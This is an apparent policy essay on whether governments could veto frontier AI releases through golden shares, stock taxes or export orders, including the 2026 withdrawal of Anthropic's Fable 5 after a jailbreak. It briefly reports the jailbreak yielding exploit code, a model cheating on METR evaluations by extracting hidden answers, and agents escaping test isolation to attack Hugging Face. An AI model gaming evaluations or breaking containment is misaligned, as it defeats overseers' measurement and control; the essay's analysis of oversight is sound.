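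Anthropic defends the override as a failsafe for an experiment, since nobody had run a company this way before and the trustees might do it badly. This is a reasonable concern, because five people who answer to no electorate and choose their own replacements could do a lot of damage with a majority of the board. Choosing directors also suits part-time trustees better than judging test results, and a board that shares their priorities may make a veto unnecessary.

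Stockholders are still most likely to use the override when the Trust's power matters most. They have little reason to organise a supermajority over a routine appointment, but they would have a strong reason if the trustees tried to replace the board to keep a valuable model off the market. OpenAI's directors faced that kind of pressure in November 2023, even though the rules contained no formal override.

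Anthropic can withdraw its main models after launch because it offers them through hosted services and does not publish their weights. If the Trust changed the board too late to prevent a launch, the board could still order the model's withdrawal, much as the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

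## Proposed public stakes in American AI companies and the law they would meet

The special shares at OpenAI and Anthropic belong to a charity and a trust, respectively. In the summer of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive each raised the idea of the American public owning part of the AI companies too. They mostly talked about money. Only Sanders's bill would give the government any power over a model release, and even that power is less certain than he has suggested.

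### What each of them proposed

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. Large AI companies would pay a one-time tax in new stock, giving the Treasury half of every class of their shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more. The tax would apply again whenever the company issued shares to anyone else. The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from data centres, AI chips, advanced robots or models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations.

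A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and choose members of each company's board. The President would appoint its seven members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's approval, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to the same party.

In August, BillTrack50's page on the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed one sponsor and no action since the Senate sent the bill to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

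In early July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had proposed giving the government a much smaller stake, 5% of OpenAI. A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, and OpenAI hoped other developers would hand over similar stakes. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. On 9 July Altman told CNBC that the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies", according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026). No agreement is publicly known.

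Trump's idea was the vaguest, as he is not known to have specified a percentage stake or any voting rights. On 5 June he said he had spoken to all the companies about a plan in which the public "essentially becomes a partner", according to Fortune (2026). This surprised some of the leading companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). He later said he would meet 12 to 15 executives and expected them to agree to "giving back".

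### What half the shares would control

*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes an article in which Sanders promised the government "an equal representation on each company's board" and the power to block harmful decisions. The bill requires the commission to fill as many seats as its shares entitle it to, which could be all of them or none, rather than reserving half for the government.

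Under Delaware's default rules, the candidates with the most votes win board seats. Suppose investors own a million shares in an AI developer, and the government receives another million, which the commission votes. If the owners of 50,000 private shares don't vote, the commission can win every seat by 1,000,000 votes to 950,000. Because small investors often don't vote, the commission would usually control a company with many small investors. If a few large investors owned the private half and voted together, the result would be a tie.

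Votes on OpenAI's directors could easily end in a tie. The OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors through its Class N shares, and Sanders's bill would give the government half of every class of shares, so the two would have equal votes. If they disagreed, the existing directors would normally stay in office, and the government might have nobody on the board until a Delaware court stepped in. The same could happen with the Class T shares that let Anthropic's Trust elect directors. Read literally, the bill would weaken the two bodies that exist to restrain these companies, though Sanders probably didn't intend that.

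Even half the seats might not be enough to stop a release. A tied vote would block a launch that needed the board's approval, but managers often launch products without asking the board, and a tied board can't forbid that. The government's directors would need a majority to order a halt or to require board approval for every release. The bill has no clause on model releases and doesn't require companies to give notice of them.

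The bill does help with divided loyalty. The government's directors could put public safety ahead of profit, whatever Delaware law or the company's charter required, and nobody could sue them for it. A director could therefore vote against a dangerous release, but it is less clear whether she could warn the commission beforehand, because the bill doesn't directly address her duty to keep the company's secrets.

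A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government no comparable power. Nobody has reported that the offer included a board seat or a veto. With ordinary shares, the government would have one vote in 20 on matters that go to all stockholders, and the Foundation would still choose the board.

### Would a government owner block too much or too little?

Sanders sees public ownership as a way to restrain AI. His office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that Americans "must have the ability to slow [AI] down" and that the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt them.

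Some critics expect the government to interfere too much. American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, predicts that officials would use the shares to pursue political agendas, and that other directors might change their votes for fear of retaliation. It also worries about the same owner being represented on every company's board. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competing companies, but all its directors would have the same goals, so it would be hard to tell coordination from agreement.

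The French state's fight with Renault, which R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* uses as a warning, shows how a government can interfere in a company it partly owns. In April 2015 the economy minister, Emmanuel Macron, had the state buy extra shares, which helped it win double voting rights against the managers' wishes. About 60% of the votes supported the managers, but they needed two-thirds to prevent this.

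This alarmed Renault's Japanese partner, Nissan, which owned 15% of Renault but could not vote those shares, while Renault owned about 43% of Nissan. The dispute lasted until December, when France agreed to cap its votes on most ordinary decisions at just under 18%.

The French state used a minority stake in Renault to defeat most of the other shareholders, but it did so in a fight over control of the company, not to block a car. An AI developer's stockholders would not normally vote on a release, so the same manoeuvre would not stop one.

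Other critics fear that a government with shares would interfere too little. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours free markets, told Reuters that an owner becomes "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" than on protecting the public (Miami Herald, *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*). From the left, LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* similarly argues that the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel has resulted in "corporate capture". When Axios reported OpenAI's offer, it noted that the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its newest models widely, and that a stake would have given the government a financial interest in that decision.

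The size of the government's financial interest depends on the proposal. OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion, at which a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion. If blocking a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $5 billion on paper. That is small compared with the roughly $7 trillion it spends each year, and it already has an interest in the company's profits because it taxes them.

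Sanders's fund would create a much stronger temptation. His office values it at $7 trillion and proposes to distribute 5% a year, or slightly over $1,000 for each American. A commission decision that cut the fund's value by a tenth would eventually cost each person about $100 a year. The commissioners could not own AI shares themselves, but everyone they answered to would receive the payments. Trump offered a similar payment to make AI more popular, saying that if Americans shared in its success, "they're going to like it better". He may be right, which is a reason to doubt that they would welcome a veto.

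Owning part of every developer would remove some of the bias. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI alone, it would gain by holding back Anthropic's models and letting OpenAI's through. If it owned 5% of both, it would lose less when customers moved from one to the other. An owner of the whole industry would also share the losses if one company's accident damaged the others. But the government would still profit from releases, and it would have to stop a dangerous model before knowing whether the model would cause an accident.

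I think too little interference is the more serious worry for dangerous models, because a government can fix it only by giving the decision to people who aren't responsible for the share price.

### Four ways to get a veto

None of the three proposals includes a right to veto a release. The government could still try to get one, but each way to do so has a different weakness.

An AI developer could agree to create a golden share through a charter amendment, which its directors would propose and its stockholders would approve. This would be easiest before the company sells shares to the public, because it has fewer owners to persuade and later buyers would know about the golden share before investing. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially for public offerings in June 2026, so that opportunity may not last. The government would also need legal authority to hold and use the share. Axios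 reported that a deal with the AI developers would probably need an act of Congress, even for an ordinary stake.

Congress could require public stakes by statute, which could cover every developer, including those that would never volunteer. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026) argues in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* that a stock tax passed by Congress would be more transparent and accountable than deals struck by the executive.

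Congress can probably tax companies in ordinary stock more freely than in golden shares. *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, proposed a one-time tax on AI companies payable in shares. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* defends the idea with a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the court considered "ordinary articles of commerce". Shares in OpenAI fit that description fairly well, but a golden share that pays no dividend and that nobody can sell does not, so Congress would do better to require one under its power to regulate commerce. If it has the votes for that, though, it could require a licence for dangerous models instead.

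**The government attaches a veto to funding.** According to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, the Trump administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, using the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act (which subsidises chip factories) and the conversion of government loans. This works on companies that need the money. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, was raising $84.75 billion from investors in June 2026 and had little reason to give the government a veto in return for a grant. A developer that ran short of cash for data centres might be more willing.

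**CFIUS makes a golden share a condition of a deal.** This is how the government got its share in U.S. Steel, but CFIUS can only review deals that involve a foreign investor. The Emirati firm MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. But CFIUS generally can't review a small stake that brings no control, board seat, sensitive technical information or say in important decisions. A developer that wanted to avoid review could offer foreign investors only stakes of this kind.

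The President can't avoid these legal limits by declaring an emergency. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, including U.S. Steel's, to prevent a strike. He argued that the army could not do without steel. In June the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power.

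Courts usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it, so Jackson placed Truman's action in the weakest category. A president who announced a veto over AI releases would need a statute to support it.

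### The case that the U.S. Steel share is lawful

The Harvard Law Review argues in *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* that the golden share would probably survive a challenge in court. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. CFIUS can impose conditions on an acquisition that threatens national security. The statute says courts may not review the President's finding that there is a threat.
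2. The conditions have to resolve the threat. Courts can review them, but the executive has already defined the threat, so a judge has little to measure them against.
3. Congress expressly authorised CFIUS to negotiate and impose conditions, which puts the President in Jackson's strongest position.
4. The companies could still argue that the share violates the Constitution, but its terms don't seem to affect any right that the Supreme Court has recognised for corporations.

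The last step relies on *Ralls*. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012, near a Navy training site. President Barack Obama ordered it to sell them. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit agreed that judges could not second-guess his finding of a threat, but held that he had taken Ralls's property without a fair procedure. The court said the government should have told Ralls what action it was taking, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The two sides settled in 2015.

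The Harvard Law Review finds no sign that Trump failed to meet this standard with U.S. Steel, and notes that a court could remedy a failure by ordering a new procedure. It adds that Nippon Steel consented and could have abandoned the purchase.

The article's defence of the U.S. Steel share is persuasive, but its account of how Trump used the share is less careful. It treats the threat over Granite City as a formal veto that saved 800 jobs, although U.S. Steel had promised no layoffs.

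Most of the argument doesn't apply to an American-owned AI developer. Without a foreign acquisition, the President can't make the unreviewable finding, and CFIUS has no authority to impose anything. Nippon could also have dropped its purchase of U.S. Steel, but the developer has no deal to abandon. If it refused the government's terms, it would still need to release models to survive.

CFIUS could review a foreign investment in an AI company, but a veto over deployments would still be poorly suited to its powers. CFIUS conditions are supposed to address a risk that comes from the transaction, and a model's dangers, unlike TikTok's, don't depend on who owns its developer. The government could argue, for example, that foreign money speeds up dangerous research, and a court might accept that. But the company could then return the money and find an American investor.

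*Ralls* itself would be fairly easy to satisfy. Much of the evidence about a model would come from the developer's own tests, so the developer would already have seen it. The government would have to explain which results worried it and consider the developer's response. In an emergency, it might be able to stop the release first and hear the response afterwards, since courts sometimes allow that when a delay would be dangerous.

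### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

The fourth step of the Harvard argument is much harder to apply to an AI developer, which can argue that it is trying to communicate something, than to a steel company that only wants to close a plant.

The claim is strongest for publishing a model's code. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled for Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The claim is weaker for model weights. Nobody can read these billions of numbers, and people download them mainly to run them, so a court could treat them as more like a machine than an essay.

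Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. Character.AI, whose chatbot a mother blamed for her son's suicide, argued that they are, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage of the case. Even if the answers are not the company's speech, its customers could claim a right to receive them.

If a release counts as speech, a veto would look like a prior restraint, an order that stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts are very reluctant to allow these, though they have occasionally done so for information about weapons. In March 1979 a judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar information. The case suggests that a government might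 be able to stop a release, but that the information might not stay secret for long.

A court would probably strike down a veto that let the government refuse any model it dislikes. A veto based on specific criteria, of the kind European law favours, would have a better chance of surviving because the government could defend it without referring to anyone's opinions.

The company's agreement to a veto would only partly help the government defend it. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not require a recipient to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in 2013, when it ruled that Congress could not make groups that fought AIDS with federal money adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The court distinguished between limits on how a group uses the government's money and attempts to control what it says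 elsewhere. By that logic, a grant for a new computing centre could probably come with a veto over models trained there, but a veto over everything the developer releases would be much harder to defend.

A company also cannot sign away other people's rights. The Harvard Law Review mentions in a footnote that officers or employees might be able to sue if a golden share violated their own rights. A researcher at an AI developer might try this if a golden share were used to stop her from publishing her work.

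### The stockholders who sued over Intel and AIG

Free-speech claims would come mostly from people who wanted the model released. A company's stockholders could also sue, claiming that their directors gave the government something valuable for nothing, as one Intel stockholder has done.

In August 2025 Intel gave the government about 9.9% of its shares. In return, the government released $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that it had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a programme for making secure chips. Intel said the stake would be passive, with no board seat or control rights.

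Richard Paisner, an Intel stockholder, asked for the company's records in November 2025. Intel refused, saying he had shown no credible basis to suspect wrongdoing. On 5 March 2026 he sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, according to The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability. The defendants include Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

Paisner alleges that Intel's directors gave away $11 billion of stock for no meaningful return because the government had threatened them. He says the contract was unlawful and that Intel's law firm had a conflict of interest because the firm had promised the Trump administration $100 million of free legal work. He also objects to the government's voting arrangement, which he says could entrench Intel's management. The D&O Diary described the newly public complaint in a June update, and no ruling on its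 merits is publicly known.

Intel has a good practical defence in its share price. By early July its shares had risen nearly 400% since the deal, Axios reported, although other chipmakers had also done well. Paisner can answer that the stock Intel gave away is now worth several times as much. An AI developer's directors would find it harder to show a gain, because a release veto brings in no money and could cost a great deal. They would be safer if they could show they had negotiated over the veto, taken independent advice and received something in return. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also cite its public purpose.

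The lawsuit over the rescue of the insurer AIG shows how hard such a case can be to win. In September 2008, when AIG was close to collapse, the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion, and the government took almost 80% of the company as part of the deal. Starr International, a large stockholder run by AIG's former chief executive Hank Greenberg, sued for at least $25 billion.

In June 2015 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims agreed with Starr that the Federal Reserve had the power to lend but not to take ownership. He awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its stockholders would probably have lost everything. In May 2017 an appeals court threw out his finding that taking ownership was illegal. It held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue, so Starr had no right to bring it. The government had lost to Union Pacific for much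 the same reason in the 1870s.

Paisner has tried to avoid this problem by filing a derivative suit, which is a suit on Intel's behalf. He will normally have to show that Intel's directors can't be trusted to decide whether the company should sue. This is easier to show if the directors approved the deal under threat.

A developer that challenged a release veto itself could still use the AIG judge's reasoning. Under that reasoning, an agency that Congress authorises to lend money for data centres can't assume it may demand control over models in exchange. The developer would own the claim, and because it wouldn't have been facing bankruptcy, it could show a loss. But Starr waited almost seven years from the rescue for its first ruling, so a government could benefit from a legally doubtful veto before a court ruled on it, as Portugal did in the Vivo sale.

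## The June 2026 order that withdrew two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models under export law, which normally governs what companies may send abroad. The government owned no part of Anthropic and had no seat on its board. The models were available again by 1 July, but in the meantime OpenAI had limited a release of its own at the government's request.

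### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending software against attack. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

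Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Amazon took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Bessent and the White House's cyber director told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the National Security Agency had verified the jailbreak, according to press reports cited in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). Amazon stood to lose money by reporting the jailbreak, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power.

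David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic mentions no such request in either of its two public accounts.

Fable had been public for three days when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those who worked at Anthropic, from accessing either model. Axios reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. By midnight neither model was available anywhere, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

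### How dangerous was the flaw?

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic published test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code.

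Anthropic's reply is strong if Amazon's report was all the government had, because attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and it had not mentioned the exploit code in its first statement. The government has not published evidence that would let outsiders compare the two accounts. Both accounts could be partly right, since the National Security Agency could confirm that the jailbreak worked without showing that it gave attackers anything new.

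### Was it an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), it was also the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

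Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine its legal basis. The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a more basic problem. Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology, and someone who sends Fable a question sees only the answer, while the model's weights stay on the server.

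Commerce could argue that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. According to the Harvard article, this argument is a stretch because the same rules don't count sharing a program's machine-readable code as a release, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Congress also seems to have had doubts about the existing law, since the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access.

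Courts may never settle the question for this order. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### The terms of return

Commerce restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, which cited "appropriate safeguards" without describing them. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

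Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment applied to the old safeguards as well, the shutdown is harder to justify.

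Lutnick attached conditions to the reversal, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Anthropic published four commitments of its own, and it is unclear how far they overlap with his conditions:

- Government partners get expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and can test the safeguards too.
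- The company quickly tells the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and its competitors on a voluntary industry standard.

The government bargained much as Nigel Lawson did over Britoil, giving up a block in return for promises. The first two promises also provide much of the information a government might want from a board seat.

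### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June, ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that it also named no statute that could support such a requirement.

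OpenAI was the next developer to hold back a model, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. OpenAI released the model widely about two weeks later, after negotiations with the administration. Altman then called the negotiations "a very productive process", while the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

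There is no sign that OpenAI received an order like Anthropic's. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI didn't need one because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, although OpenAI had other reasons to please Washington, including its proposal for a government stake in the company. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people told CNBC in mid-July that the administration had also begun deciding who could use new frontier models early, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official again denied that the government approved releases.

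The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large developers have read it but open-source developers were largely left out. The threshold that decides which models the framework covers is classified.

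Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the text. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Its index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

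The public therefore can't tell how many models have gone through the framework or whether it has delayed any. OpenAI told the administration when it slowed work on Astra in August, but it is unclear whether the framework had anything to do with that.

### Favouritism and the case for acting first

The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use these powers to hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps a company in which his family had invested. That scenario is hypothetical, but Anthropic had reason to be suspicious. The Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, a label the company was fighting in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

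The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the charge that the administration was only punishing Anthropic, but doesn't eliminate it, because OpenAI could negotiate a slower launch while Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down a product people were already using.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless gives the best defence of the order, that a cautious government stops the export first and settles the technical merits later. Waiting risks a cyberattack that nobody can undo, while a hosted model can come back in three weeks. Even the Center for American Progress, which wants Congress to limit the power to issue such orders, accepts that this one may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

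But acting first requires some idea of how serious a flaw has to be. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling every model with a narrow one would therefore halt nearly all new releases. It has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first measure.

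### What Amodei had asked for

Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

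The power would cover only those four risks and include protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process, and said this order did not meet that standard.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Rich companies can more easily afford compulsory testing, though a computing threshold would exempt many smaller developers. The proposal alone would not have prevented the argument over Fable. Amodei's list includes cyberattacks, so the two sides could still have disagreed about whether the risk was unacceptable, but they would have had an outside assessment to discuss.

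### What a golden share would have changed

A golden share would have added little in June, because the US government had another control over Anthropic. Britain could likewise give up its golden share in BAA because ministers had other controls over the airports. Suppose, though, that the US government had held a golden share in Anthropic that required its consent to release a model and to keep it in service.

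The share would have been most useful before 9 June, when Anthropic would have needed permission to launch. But the government had already tested Fable's safeguards and is not known to have objected, so it would probably have consented. Once Amazon reported the jailbreak, the government could have withdrawn its consent as quickly as Lutnick sent his letter. If Anthropic had refused to comply, the government would have needed a court order, whereas wilfully breaking export rules is a crime.

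A golden share in Anthropic would also have bound only that company. Commerce can write to any American developer that serves foreigners, although in this case it wrote only to Anthropic. Adam Gleave of the safety research group FAR.AI told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market".

The export order left a large gap because it did not legally prevent Americans from using Fable. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that verified every customer's nationality could have kept serving Americans, including those who wanted to use the model to hack a hospital. A golden share with a consent right over the whole service would have covered all users.

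The government would not have learned about the jailbreak any sooner with a golden share or a board seat, because Amazon discovered it. The government needed people who could judge how serious the discovery was. A golden share would not add to CAISI's operating budget, which is $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year for the work the administration has assigned it.

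A golden share would have been easier to defend in court in one respect, because the government could have relied on Anthropic's charter without having to argue that answering a question is an export. The company or its users could still have raised free-speech objections. The export order is harder to challenge than most government decisions because the export statute exempts Commerce from much of the usual court review. A challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. With either a share or an export letter, the government doesn't have to explain itself publicly unless the rules require it.

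Lutnick's letter did restrict use inside the company, by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from both models. The legal case for that was fairly strong where those employees handled the weights themselves. Rozenshtein notes that such a ban could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. The letter also didn't limit how American employees used the models. A consent right over internal deployment could cover all staff, if the government knew what they were doing with the models. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company every quarter, whether or not it plans to release them. Those assessments would help a government use either a consent right or an order like Lutnick's.

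A golden share would have a clearer advantage over an export letter for open-weight models. Export rules generally exempt software that a company has already published, so officials would have to learn the release date and send a letter before it. With a golden share, the developer would have to ask them before publishing.

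## A release veto worked through step by step

No government is known to hold a golden share that covers the release of AI models, so the easiest way to test one is to invent it. Suppose Tarnbrook, an AI developer incorporated in Delaware, has issued a single special share to the US government. Its charter contains this clause:

> The Company may not deploy a model above the capability threshold without the written consent of the holder of the special share.

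In January 2027 Tarnbrook finishes training a model called Heron, which it plans to launch on Friday 30 April. Heron can guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through making a biological weapon. Tarnbrook's managers don't know this and think the model is safe.

### The threshold

Tarnbrook's charter sets the threshold at "substantial help" with making such a weapon and has the company test whether a model meets it. The company's safety team gets mixed results and concludes that Heron falls just short, so the company does not tell the government.

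Real developers already face decisions this close. Anthropic assessed its own model, Mythos 5, when releasing it. The company judged that the model did not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but openly called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

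A numerical threshold can be just as open to interpretation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these figures robust. If Tarnbrook's charter had set the threshold at 40 hours, whether the government had a veto would have depended on how METR scored the cheating.

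Computing power is easier to measure, but Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many compute thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He would rather regulate the developer than the individual model. A charter can do something similar by covering every new model unless outside testers have found that it falls below the threshold. That would cover many harmless models, so the government would need a quick way to exempt small ones.

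The threshold should determine which models the government examines, not which ones it vetoes, because good safeguards can make a dangerous model acceptable to release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 although it had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

### Internal use and updates

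Tarnbrook's engineers have been using Heron since February to write code and run experiments. The company's lawyers read "deploy" as "release to customers", so nobody has asked for consent.

Legislators have left similar gaps. Kwon and Casper found that a proposed federal law on AI risk could be enforced only after a developer released a system externally. Laws in California and New York do cover internal use, but they leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Neither law specifies which changes to a model require a new disclosure between regular reports.

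Updates would also complicate the veto at Tarnbrook. If the government approves Heron in April and the company makes it much better at biology in May, it is unclear whether the approval still applies. Ball wrote in 2025 that developers were already adjusting their models' weights almost every week. Larger releases are also frequent. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, a safety report on *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

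A good rule would require fresh consent when an update raises the model's score on a listed test by a set amount, weakens a safeguard, or gives the model new permissions, such as the power to start training runs. If the government had to approve every weekly adjustment, it would soon approve them without reviewing them. If it had to approve only models with new names, Tarnbrook could avoid review by making major changes to Heron without renaming it.

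The definition of "deploy" should cover any use outside an isolated test. It has to allow testing, or nobody could find out whether Heron was dangerous. The isolation also has to work, which it did not when OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests and attacked Hugging Face.

### Notice

Suppose Tarnbrook accepts that Heron needs consent and asks for it on Wednesday 28 April, two days before the launch. The charter sets no notice period. Whether the government approves or refuses, it will be deciding without knowing much about the model.

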